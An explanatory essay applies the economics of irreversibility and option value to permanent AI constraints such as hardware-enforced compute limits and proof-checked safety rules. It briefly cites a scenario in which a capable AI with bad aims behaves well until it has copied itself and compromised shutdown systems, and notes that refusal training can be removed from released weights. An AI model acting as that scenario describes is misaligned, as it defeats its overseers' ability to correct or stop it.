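# When to bind AI behavior permanently: irreversibility and the value of waiting

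## The decision and the economics behind it

A permanent constraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule about its behavior that no later decision can change or remove. Hardly any of the rules that govern AI today are permanent. Legislatures repeal laws, companies rewrite policies, and a developer who dislikes how a model behaves can retrain it. But several researchers have proposed enforcing rules through mathematical proof and tamper-proof hardware, and a rule enforced this way might stay in force long after the people who chose it had changed their minds or died. Anyone able to adopt such a rule has to decide whether to do so, and when. Permanence protects a good rule from any future government, company or AI system that would weaken it, but it also prevents people from fixing a rule that turns out to be bad.

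Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar decision of whether to build on land that can't be restored afterwards. They found that a project can be worth delaying even when a fair estimate puts its benefits above its costs, because people may learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. How far this applies to AI depends partly on what might go wrong during the delay.

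### Enforcement by proof and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They proposed writing a specification, meaning a precise and usually formal statement of what a system must or must not do, and having secure hardware check each action against it beforehand. A DNA synthesis machine would not start without a proof of safety, and an AI chip would run only programs that carried a proof of their own compliance. Such proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and one proof checker they cite is 300 lines long. Because the machine would be physically unable to break the rule, compliance would no longer depend on anyone's fear of legal punishment.

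*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups this and several related lines of research under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and identifies three parts they share. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. Ideally this evidence is a formal proof, and otherwise it is something like an upper limit on the probability of failure. One example in the paper is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin and to accept useful ones, so the system has to verify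 that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound.

A guarantee of this sort depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it, and it weakens as the period it covers gets longer. Under a rule given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports only about 37 percent confidence that the system will stay safe in the real world. They suggest that developers could deploy a system for a limited time, verify it again at the end, and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode if it fails. So the framework does not call for binding AI permanently, although it provides some of the means to do so.

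The specification is a bigger worry for anyone who wants a rule to last. Engineers routinely write specifications for things like collision avoidance in robots, but nobody has a satisfactory formal version of "never give harmful advice". One can substitute something measurable that usually goes along with harm. However, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the substitute may stop corresponding to harm once a capable system starts optimizing for it. A verifier would not catch this, because it checks only whether the system meets the specification, however poor that specification may be.

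The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched a program on the framework in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". AI then advanced faster than the program had planned for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a round of specialized machine-learning research because general-purpose models would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for producing and checking proofs. She also judged timely international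 consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and turned the program toward making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. ARIA's current program page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives a total budget of £59 million and lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. The program ends in late 2027.

While the political hope receded, formal proof became much more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification had previously taken years of expert effort, too much for most real projects. Such methods can prove that a system's behavior is "confined to its specification", in the words of a funding call from ARIA (2026). People can often say what the specification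 should be for a software library, but they mostly cannot yet do so for an AI system that acts in the open world. The ability to make a rule permanent may well arrive before anyone knows which rules should be permanent.

Rules for AI can also be enforced through hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which monitors everything that goes in or out and can block operations that break a set of rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the chip's secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. Most of the design is meant to allow change. The power to update the rules could lie with the chip's owner or with a quorum of states, and a chip might stop working unless it received an update every three months or so. Some parts are harder to change.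 Owners could commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, during which even they could not revoke it. A chip might also have a baseline set of rules to fall back on when its current ones expire. Petrie and colleagues warn that it would be difficult to make users update this baseline, so nobody could reliably fix its bugs later.

This is why enforcement of either kind could outlast the people who agreed to it. A law needs police, judges and politicians who go on supporting it, and in practice it lapses when they stop. A chip with a rule built into it needs no such support, and it goes on blocking the forbidden operation for as long as it works. Where an update requires the signatures of several states, one state that refuses to sign, or has ceased to exist, may be enough to keep the old rule in place. (Chips and proofs are not the only routes by which an AI rule can become permanent.)

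### Four choices

One rule that Petrie and colleagues think such chips could enforce is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. The people who could adopt this limit have four choices.

- They can bind permanently now, by building the limit into hardware in such a way that nobody can raise it later.
- They can wait and decide later. No limit applies for the time being, but they keep the means of imposing a permanent one and go on finding out whether it would help.
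- They can bind revisably. The limit applies from today, and a stated procedure, such as a vote among the participating states, can raise or remove it.
- They can decide never to bind, and let the means of doing so lapse.

Waiting and never binding look the same on the first day, since neither puts a rule in force. But waiting requires somebody to maintain the hardware, the agreements and the research, which takes money and attention. A revisable constraint also postpones the permanent decision, but provides some protection in the meantime.

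The choice is hard because nobody can be sure how good the rule is. A sound rule would do more good than harm if it stayed in force forever, and a flawed rule would do more harm than good. A computation limit could be either. Petrie and colleagues expect that researchers may come to see models with certain designs as much less risky than others, in which case a fixed limit on all models would block a lot of harmless and useful work. Training methods might also improve until a dangerous model could be trained with much less computation than the limit allows. A permanent constraint could not be adjusted in either case. Making the constraint revisable would allow adjustment but create a risk of wrongful repeal, the later removal of a sound rule, perhaps by people who find it inconvenient.

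Comparing the choices takes a few ideas from economics. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a rule with an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 30 units of harm has an expected value of 2. Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit of 105 next year counts as 100 today. The discount rate matters a lot here because most of the effects of a permanent rule lie far in the future. An irreversible choice is one that is impossible or very difficult to undo, like felling an ancient forest. A hazard is the chance that an irreversible catastrophe happens during a stated period. A hazard of 1 percent a year comes to nearly 10 percent over a decade.

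### The forest and the factory

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when a society should develop a wilderness that it could not later restore. The usual method was to estimate the expected benefits of development and of preservation, and to choose the option with the larger benefits. That method treats the decision as now or never, even though the people making it could often postpone it.

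The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with a forest that could become farmland. People know fairly well what the farmland would yield, but much less about what the forest is worth, because it may or may not contain very valuable genetic information. Suppose that, averaged over both possibilities, the forest is worth somewhat less than the farm. Clearing it then has a positive expected value even after subtracting the forest's value, so an ordinary analysis favors clearing it.

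But the owners could leave the forest standing for a while and find out how valuable it is. If it proves valuable, they keep it and avoid an expensive mistake. If not, they clear it then and lose only the extra income from clearing it earlier. In the OECD's invented figures, keeping a valuable forest for two periods is worth 320, while keeping it for the first and clearing it in the second is worth 140. For a poor forest, the values are 60 and 140, so the best decision in the second period depends on which kind of forest it is. In this example, waiting is better than clearing the forest at once, which is better than promising to preserve it forever.

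The argument depends on irreversibility. If the owners could restore the forest, they could clear it today and correct the mistake later. In practice irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the OECD chapter mentions that a new forest may look much like the old one but differ ecologically. The argument also depends on the owners having some prospect of learning more while they wait. If no amount of study would settle what the forest is worth, they will know no more after the delay than before it.

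Economists call the gain from learning something before an irreversible choice quasi-option value. Delay can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it. If everyone already knows that a road to a forest will open in five years, farming there may be more profitable once it opens, so owners may gain by waiting. This gain is simple option value, and the two together make up the value of waiting.

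Twenty years after Arrow, Fisher and Henry, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the option's value is one of the costs of building. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year. The item sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. With interest at 10 percent, building immediately has an expected profit of $600 in today's money. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, has an expected profit of $773, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale.

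It is less clear how much this matters outside textbook examples, and the OECD chapter found only a handful of attempts to measure it. In 2002, Bulte and colleagues studied tropical forests in Costa Rica and concluded that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a much bigger effect in 2008, when they surveyed people about cleaner water at Clear Lake, Iowa. The cost people attached to committing before they could learn more was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people.

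In the AI case, adopting a permanent constraint corresponds to clearing the forest because it is the step that nobody can take back, although people who favor such constraints tend to see them as the cautious option, much as conservationists see preservation. The prospect of learning more therefore counts against adopting a permanent constraint today, even if the constraint has positive expected value. The comparison is limited because the forest was in no danger while its owners decided, whereas an AI system without adequate constraints might cause an irreversible catastrophe in the meantime. The same difficulty arises in the OECD chapter's discussion of climate change. Governments that postpone action avoid spending money they could never recover, but the planet keeps warming while they wait, and a sound analysis has to include both losses.

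## Finding out how reversible each choice is

In climate policy, as in the AI case, governments permanently lose something whether they act or wait, so advice to "keep your options open" doesn't help them much. They have to compare how much they would permanently lose under each course. Robert Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, showed how to make this comparison with numbers.

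### A model of when to act

Pindyck imagines a society that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Every ton in the environment does $20 of damage annually, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollution breaks down each year. A policy could end the emissions permanently for $2 billion, which nobody could ever recover. If E stands for yearly emissions, D for the yearly damage per ton, r for the discount rate and d for the rate of breakdown, then the damage from emitting forever, in today's money, is

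E × D / (r × (r + d)).

At a discount rate of 4 percent this comes to $2.5 billion. The policy would prevent $0.5 billion more damage than it costs, so on a conventional analysis society should adopt it today.

In ten years the damage per ton will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances, and stay there. The policy pays for itself only if the damage is above $16 a ton, so a society that waits will adopt it at $30 and reject it at $10. Waiting gives society an even chance of never paying the $2 billion, and postpones the payment otherwise. Pindyck values this saving at $1.330 billion in today's money, and society gives it up by adopting the policy now.

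Adopting the policy now, however, would prevent some damage. Ten more years of emissions would do $0.824 billion of harm. If the damage per ton then turned out to be low, society would keep emitting forever, and the chance of this adds another $0.419 billion in expected harm. The total gain from acting now is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million.

The result changes if pollution lasts longer. When Pindyck halves the rate of breakdown to 1 percent, the saving from waiting stays at $1.330 billion, but the gain from acting now rises to $1.492 billion, so society should adopt the policy at once. This change doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility, because pollution that lasts longer also does more total harm. By the formula above, the policy's net benefit in a conventional analysis doubles to $1 billion.

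One might expect that a wider range of possible harm would be a reason to act sooner. In this model it is a reason to wait. Suppose the damage will turn out to be either zero or $40 a ton, so that the average is still $20. The advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, and even with the slower rate of breakdown it is $341 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", adapting an idea of the economist Ben Bernanke's. If the damage turns out to be high, society ends up with the policy whether it acted early or late, so the news doesn't change what it does. If the damage turns out to be low, a society that acted early has wasted $2 billion and one that waited has not. For a given average, then, the value of waiting depends only on how good the good news might be. (The calculation does include the harm from ten more years of pollution in the bad case, but that harm enters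 through the average, which hasn't changed.)

The principle assumes that the policy will still work if society adopts it ten years late. A catastrophe during the delay would make this assumption false, because the bad news would come too late for anyone to act on it.

Pindyck also considers a policy that society can repeal after ten years, recovering a share of the $2 billion. This might be possible if much of the cost consists of yearly payments that stop on repeal. If the damage turns out to be low, repeal makes sense only if society recovers more than 62.5 percent. Below that, people would keep a policy they regretted, and the right to repeal it would be worth nothing. If they can recover 90 percent, adopting the policy today beats waiting by $98 million. The two options are equally good at about 75 percent. So a policy that society should postpone if it is permanent may be worth adopting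 today if most of its cost can be recovered. This supports considering revisable constraints as well as permanent binding and waiting.

However, Pindyck doubts that repeal is usually so easy. Adopting a policy is very difficult politically, and so is changing one already in force. He thinks policies such as the US Clean Air Act are often irreversible in practice.

Pommeret and Prieur (2013), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, confirmed that a policy's irreversibility is a reason to adopt it later or make it weaker, while irreversible damage is a reason to adopt it sooner or make it stronger. It is harder to say which effect is usually larger. In a second model, Pindyck let society adopt the policy at any time and assumed that the pollution never breaks down. With the yearly cost of damage varying by about 20 percent, the policy's benefits still had to be more than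 twice its cost to justify adopting it. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims notes that the irreversibility of a policy's costs often has the larger effect. Sims, who studied the invasion of Lake Michigan by Asian carp, also suggests that people who disagree about environmental policy may be disagreeing about how reversible the damage is. So the permanence of a harm does not by itself justify immediate action, at least when the harm builds up gradually.

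### Applying the model to AI

Each quantity in Pindyck's example has a rough counterpart in the decision whether to limit training computation permanently.

| Pindyck's example | A permanent computation limit |
|---|---|
| The policy's cost, $2 billion | The useful work that the limit would prevent |
| Yearly emissions, 300,000 tons | Dangerous models that developers train each year without a limit |
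| Accumulated pollution | Dangerous models already in use, and the lasting effects of earlier ones |
| Rate of breakdown, 2 percent a year | How fast people can withdraw such models or repair the harm |
| Damage per ton, $10 or $30 | How harmful the models turn out to be |
| Share of the cost recovered on repeal | Zero, because nobody can repeal the limit |
| Delay of ten years | The time until governments reconsider |

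In Pindyck's example, society knows in advance what the policy will cost, but nobody knows what a computation limit would cost. This makes waiting more valuable, because people might learn during the delay that the models are less dangerous than they feared, or that the limit is flawed and a different rule would work better. But emissions in Pindyck's example stay the same from year to year, whereas AI systems are becoming more capable, so each year of delay may add more danger than the last.

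How quickly harm fades is especially hard to estimate because it varies so much from one harm to another. When a model misbehaves today, its developer can usually shut it down and update it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare this to a manufacturer recalling a faulty car. But they argue that a more capable system with bad aims might behave well until it had copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. A recall would then be close to impossible. Developers already face a similar problem when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because they can't retrieve the copies.

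MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about permanent political power. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who may change sides. A robot army that obeyed one person would remove that check, and better surveillance could expose dissenters before they organized. So a society that declines to bind AI could end up under permanent rules that someone else chose. For harms like these, the rate of breakdown might be close to zero, and leaving AI unbound would be as irreversible as binding it.

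How easily a decision to have no rule can be reversed depends on the AI system. The effects of leaving a customer-service chatbot unregulated for a year are easy to put right, but those of doing the same with an automated army may not be, even if both choices look like the same policy of waiting.

### How hard AI rules are to undo

The rules themselves vary just as much in how easily they can be changed. Model specifications, the documents in which a developer describes how it wants its models to behave, are among the easiest to change. Developers write them largely in ordinary language, so a verifier could not check them as it would a formal specification. OpenAI revised its own on October 29, 2026. The document is now based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company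 also dropped most of its rules about style, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

Some of the changes affected safety. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had kept its "red line" principles unchanged and added a section that tells models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. But it had also moved a rule about controlling and communicating side effects to a lower level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may make little practical difference. OpenAI was free to strengthen one safety rule and weaken another on the same day. It can easily correct a mistake in the document, though it still has to train its models to follow the new text. The drawback of this flexibility is that the document hardly binds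 OpenAI.

Laws take more effort to change, but officials can weaken one without repealing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the US War Powers Resolution, which requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Members of Congress proposed bills to revise or replace it in 2014, 2021 and 2023, and none became law. Yet in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 60-day limit therefore did not apply. An AI law might also be hard to correct and easy to evade. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a stated date, would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

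A state needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty, but it can often leave on its own. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could remove this option. Two countries might build an agreement into their automated militaries in a way that each could verify, or have independent "treaty bots" enforce it. If they set up the agreement to last indefinitely, it would stay in force even after both countries came to regret it. The same technology could let one country make a threat it could not withdraw, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would hurt the country itself.

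How reversible a hardware rule is depends largely on who can update it. A chip whose owner can change its rules is about as flexible as a company policy, while one that needs signatures from several governments may be harder to change than a treaty. Chips also wear out and go out of date, so even a rule that nobody can update lasts only if manufacturers build it into the replacements. Making a hardware rule permanent therefore requires control over future chip production. Patell and Guest also note that the more flexible designs may still need several years of development.

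Hardware can instead be used to penalize a country for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The choice would still be reversible, so the potential loss has to be large enough to deter the United States from reversing it. That is difficult to ensure, because advanced AI might make the United States so much richer that a loss that seems enormous today would be trivial, or it might take the chips back by force.

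The most lasting rules might be values trained into AI systems that go on to build other AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that religions and constitutions have survived for centuries partly because people can copy their texts exactly. AI might make it possible to copy a whole regime in the same way. A government could save one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so loyalty would not weaken as it can when human officials are succeeded by people who grew up in different circumstances, some of whom disagree with them. If people depended on those systems to develop new ones, they might have no independent way to start again.

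### Foreclosing a choice on purpose

A rule is sometimes useful only because its author cannot change it later. Patell and Guest consider what might happen if the United States seemed likely to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. Its rivals might attack first to prevent this, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could promise restraint, but its rivals would have reason to doubt the promise. Governments change, and a government may become more aggressive once it has overwhelming power. A country in that position might also care much less about its reputation or about losing money by breaking its word.

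One answer is what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival in this way. The United States might build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, such as designing powerful new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for this purpose, even when the operator orders them to. If rivals were sure that such a guarantee was in place, they would not need to trust American intentions.

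It would be hard to guarantee that AI systems will never help people design weapons. Developers cannot yet make a system reliably refuse a given kind of request, and users have often found ways around safeguards. Removing dangerous abilities is also difficult, since they may emerge as a by-product of general improvement. A system that can't design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that help people design them, so a full guarantee might have to rule out a lot of valuable research.

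Rivals would also need evidence that every powerful system they knew about obeyed the guarantee and that no secret system existed. Gathering it could require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the United States, but American developers would want to keep their methods private. Inspecting a model once would not be enough, because anyone with access to its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

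The problem becomes harder when AI systems help build their successors. Each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee, and this refusal would have to survive many generations. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult. For now, a government probably could not bind AI systems' values permanently even if it decided to. A rule that people wrongly believed to be permanent could be worse than an openly temporary one, because they might stop preparing for its failure.

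Patell and Guest also worry about what would happen if somebody solved these problems. Many safety researchers regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for preventing accidents, and a guarantee that lasted through successive systems would require deliberately suppressing that ability. The methods for locking in respect for other countries' sovereignty could also lock in principles that were badly chosen or malicious. Developing the methods may itself be hard to reverse, so this risk matters even before anyone adopts a permanent constraint. A government might invent them to protect a sound rule and later be unable to stop others from using them for a flawed one.

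Permanence may not be necessary even here. If rivals expect to catch up with the United States eventually, or to gain some other advantage, they would need reassurance only until then. Patell and Guest think measures short of a complete guarantee could prevent a war if rivals were already unsure whether the United States would gain such power or want to use it against them.

### Real options for and against regulation

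Writers on AI policy have drawn different conclusions from the economics of waiting. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Will Rinehart argues against passing AI laws early because passing a law uses up the regulator's option to wait, much as building the factory uses up the firm's. He is especially critical of hurried state laws. Companies often want clear rules because uncertainty is costly for them, but Rinehart warns that badly designed rules could leave everyone worse off.

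Rinehart thinks waiting is fairly safe because the law already covers much of what AI does. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and regulators can also protect consumers and recall products. His only point about existential risks is that detecting them is more important than preventing them.

Rinehart counts the irreversible costs of regulating too early and assumes existing law can deal with most harms in the meantime. In Pindyck's terms, he assumes the pollution breaks down quickly. That may be reasonable for a biased hiring program, which a court can order a company to stop using. It is much less convincing for irreparable harms, since detection helps only if there is still time to respond. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats an earlier warning in the economics literature that a chance to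 decide later is a real option only if, among other things, the possible losses are bounded. In *The Suicide Region*, an analysis of the race between the United States and China to build highly capable AI, Tan (2025) points out that the losses from a failure there could far exceed the money invested.

Rinehart's argument also works only if regulation is hard to undo. If a state could repeal a bad AI law and recover most of its cost, Pindyck's figures would support passing the law now. Rinehart could reply that legislatures seldom repeal laws, and that a start-up that closed because of a law will not reopen after its repeal. Both points have some merit, but his reasoning is a stronger case against a permanent constraint, which nobody could ever repeal, than against the state laws he criticizes.

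In a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) start from the same theory but favor regulation. Because AI might cause "near-existential" harm, they want policymakers to err on the side of caution. They would treat a regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Regulators would monitor its effects and reopen their decisions as new evidence arrived. This approach takes into account the irreversible harm that too little regulation could cause, and it tries to keep the costs of regulation recoverable. It resembles the version of Pindyck's example in which society adopts the policy immediately because it can recover 90 percent of the cost.

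The proposal depends on regulators reopening their decisions. The failed attempts to revise the War Powers Resolution suggest that a legal power to change a rule may not be much use in practice. Companies that profit from an existing rule may also lobby to keep it. If society could recover only 60 percent of the cost in Pindyck's example, the right to repeal the policy would be worth nothing, and waiting would again be the better choice.

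## Calculating what waiting is worth

In Pindyck's pollution example, waiting ten years was worth $87 million more than acting at once. That figure combines quasi-option value (the gain from learning) with simple option value (the gain from being able to act later). For a rule on AI, it helps to measure the two separately, because research might stall while governments can still impose the rule, or succeed after they have lost the power to do so.

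Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed how to do this with a model that has only two periods.

### Acting now, waiting and never acting

In Traeger's model, a decision-maker either acts (x₁ = 1) or waits (x₁ = 0) in the first period. Acting is irreversible, so a decision-maker who acts in the first period is still committed in the second (x₂ = 1), while one who waits can choose again. Between the periods, the decision-maker learns θ, a fact about the consequences that was unknown at first. The benefit in the first period, u₁, depends on the first choice. The benefit in the second period, u₂, depends on both choices and on θ. The second period can stand for the whole of the future. E means expected value.

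The value of acting now is

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

News about θ doesn't affect this value, because nothing is left to decide when it arrives. The value of waiting depends on what the decision-maker can do afterwards.

- **Waiting with learning:** Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The decision-maker finds out θ and then chooses x₂.
- **Waiting without learning:** Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The decision-maker can still act in the second period (the "p" is for postponement) but knows no more than before.
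- **Never acting:** Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]. The choice is now or never, and the decision-maker has let it pass.

The first two formulas differ only in the order of "E" and "max". A decision-maker who will learn θ picks the best action for each possible θ and then averages the results. One who will not learn θ has to average each action's results over every possible θ first, and then pick the single action with the best average.

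Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments are deciding whether to impose a permanent limit on training computation, either now or in the next period. They think there is a 70 percent chance that the limit is sound. From the second period on, a sound limit would do 100 units of good and a flawed one 100 units of harm. Binding now would also do 10 units of good on average during the first period, because some protection would start earlier. Never binding is worth 0.

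| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bind now | 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 | 50 |
| Wait and learn whether the limit is sound | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 | 70 |
| Wait without learning | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 | 40 |
| Never bind | 0 | 0 |

Governments that wait and learn impose the limit if it is sound and drop it if it is flawed. Those that wait and learn nothing still think in the second period that the limit is probably sound, so they impose it and take the same risk as if they had not waited, but they have lost the first 10 units. The figure of 70 holds only if the evidence completely settles whether the limit is sound, which it seldom would, and no catastrophe happens in the meantime.

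### The two parts of the value of waiting

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis calculates a net present value, NPV, by comparing action now with no action ever:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 50 − 0 = 50.

Since this is positive, the analysis recommends binding now. To correct it, Traeger calculates quasi-option value (QOV) and simple option value (SOV), both for someone who has already decided to hold off:

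QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 70 − 40 = 30

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 40 − 0 = 40.

Neither can be negative, because a decision-maker is free to ignore the information or to leave the option unused.

The correct decision rule follows in two steps. Acting now is better than waiting if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns the left side into the net present value and the right side into the sum of the two option values. So people should act now only if

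NPV > QOV + SOV.

For the computation limit, 50 is less than 70, and the governments should wait.

Simple option value comes from the good that the limit would do, but it still counts against binding today because governments that wait lose only 10 of the 50 units, the part that only an early limit could provide. They can still get the other 40 next period. The quasi-option value of 30 equals the expected harm from a flawed limit, 0.3 × 100. Without new evidence, the governments would adopt the limit in the second period anyway, so evidence is useful to them only when it stops them from adopting a flawed one.

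Binding now is therefore better only if the early benefit exceeds the expected harm from a flawed limit, which is 30 in this example. This makes the length of the delay important. If the limit did 10 units of good every two years and the evidence took four years to arrive, binding now would be worth 60 and waiting would still be better. If the evidence took eight years, binding now would be worth 80, and the governments should not wait.

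The amount of good a sound limit would do doesn't affect how far waiting is ahead. If it would do 1,000 units of good instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, binding now would be worth 680 and waiting 700, so waiting would still be ahead by 20. In this model, a large eventual benefit is no reason to hurry, because governments that wait will get it too, although people often argue that a safeguard is too valuable to postpone. Governments have a reason to hurry only if they would lose something by waiting. This matches Pindyck's good news principle and, like that principle, assumes that the later decision will come in time.

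Discounting favors acting now. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Doing it now has an expected value of 1. Anyone who waits will do it only if the return is 4, which gives an expected value of 1.5, but both the cost and the return come one period later. Waiting is better if a unit of benefit next period counts for more than two-thirds of a unit today. With the computation limit, waiting remains better under heavier discounting. If the governments counted second-period effects at less than a third of face value, the 10 units available today would outweigh the expected harm of a flawed limit, and they should bind now.

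### How sure people need to be

The governments might well disagree about the probability that the limit is sound. The table below varies that probability and keeps the other numbers fixed. Its last column gives the option value as Dixit and Pindyck define it.

| Chance that the limit is sound | Bind now | Wait and learn | QOV | SOV | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
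| 50% | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 70% | 50 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 0 |

If the choice were now or never, the governments should bind whenever the chance of a sound limit was above 45 percent. If they can wait and learn, they should bind now only if that chance is above 90 percent. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, found a similar gap for a factory that costs $800. Its product sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50. A firm that could invest only today should do so if the chance of the higher price is above 20 percent, but a firm that can wait a year should invest today only if that chance is above 88 percent.

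Learning is worth most when the chance is 50 percent. Near either end of the range, people already have a good idea of what they will eventually do, and the evidence will probably confirm it. Learning still has some value there. At 95 percent the quasi-option value is 5, but the governments should still bind now, so a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting.

The top row matters to opponents of the limit. They would be right to reject it today, since binding now has a value of −30. But deciding never to bind would give up an option worth 30, because there is still a 30 percent chance that the limit would do a lot of good. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes the general point about companies adopting AI that if waiting costs nothing, it is never worse than rejecting adoption permanently. If keeping the choice open costs money, never binding can be the better decision, but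 here only if that cost is more than 30.

### A different option value

Dixit and Pindyck's option value, DPOV, measures how much better off people are when they can wait than when they must choose between now and never. In Traeger's notation,

DPOV = max[V(1), Vˡ(0)] − max[V(1), Vⁿ(0)].

For the computation limit, this is 70 − 50 = 20. If the governments had to decide now or never, they would bind and get 50. Being able to wait raises that to 70, so they should give up as much as 20 to keep the decision open. Traeger derives a rule from this quantity. If it is positive, the decision maker should wait. If it is zero, they should act now when the net present value is positive and drop the project otherwise.

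Economists disagreed for several years about whether this was the same as quasi-option value. Anthony Fisher, who wrote the 1974 paper with Arrow, thought it was. He presented a proof in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), which appeared in a journal in 2000. The intuition was that postponing a decision is valuable only because people learn in the meantime, and learning is valuable only because they can postpone. The result would have let environmental economists borrow freely from the much larger literature on financial options.

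In the proof, Fisher wrote the option value as the difference between two maximums, one with learning and one without, and cancelled the terms that appeared in both. The cancellation is valid only if waiting is the better choice in both cases. For the computation limit, with learning, waiting is worth 70 and binding now is worth 50, but without learning, waiting is worth only 40 and binding now is still worth 50. The correct option value is therefore 70 − 50 = 20, but Fisher's method gives 70 − 40 = 30.

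*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) rejected the proof. It split Dixit and Pindyck's value into quasi-option value and a missing term, the "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from delaying the project without learning anything. For the limit, the pure postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − V(1) = 40 − 50 = −10, and adding it to the quasi-option value of 30 gives Dixit and Pindyck's value of 20.

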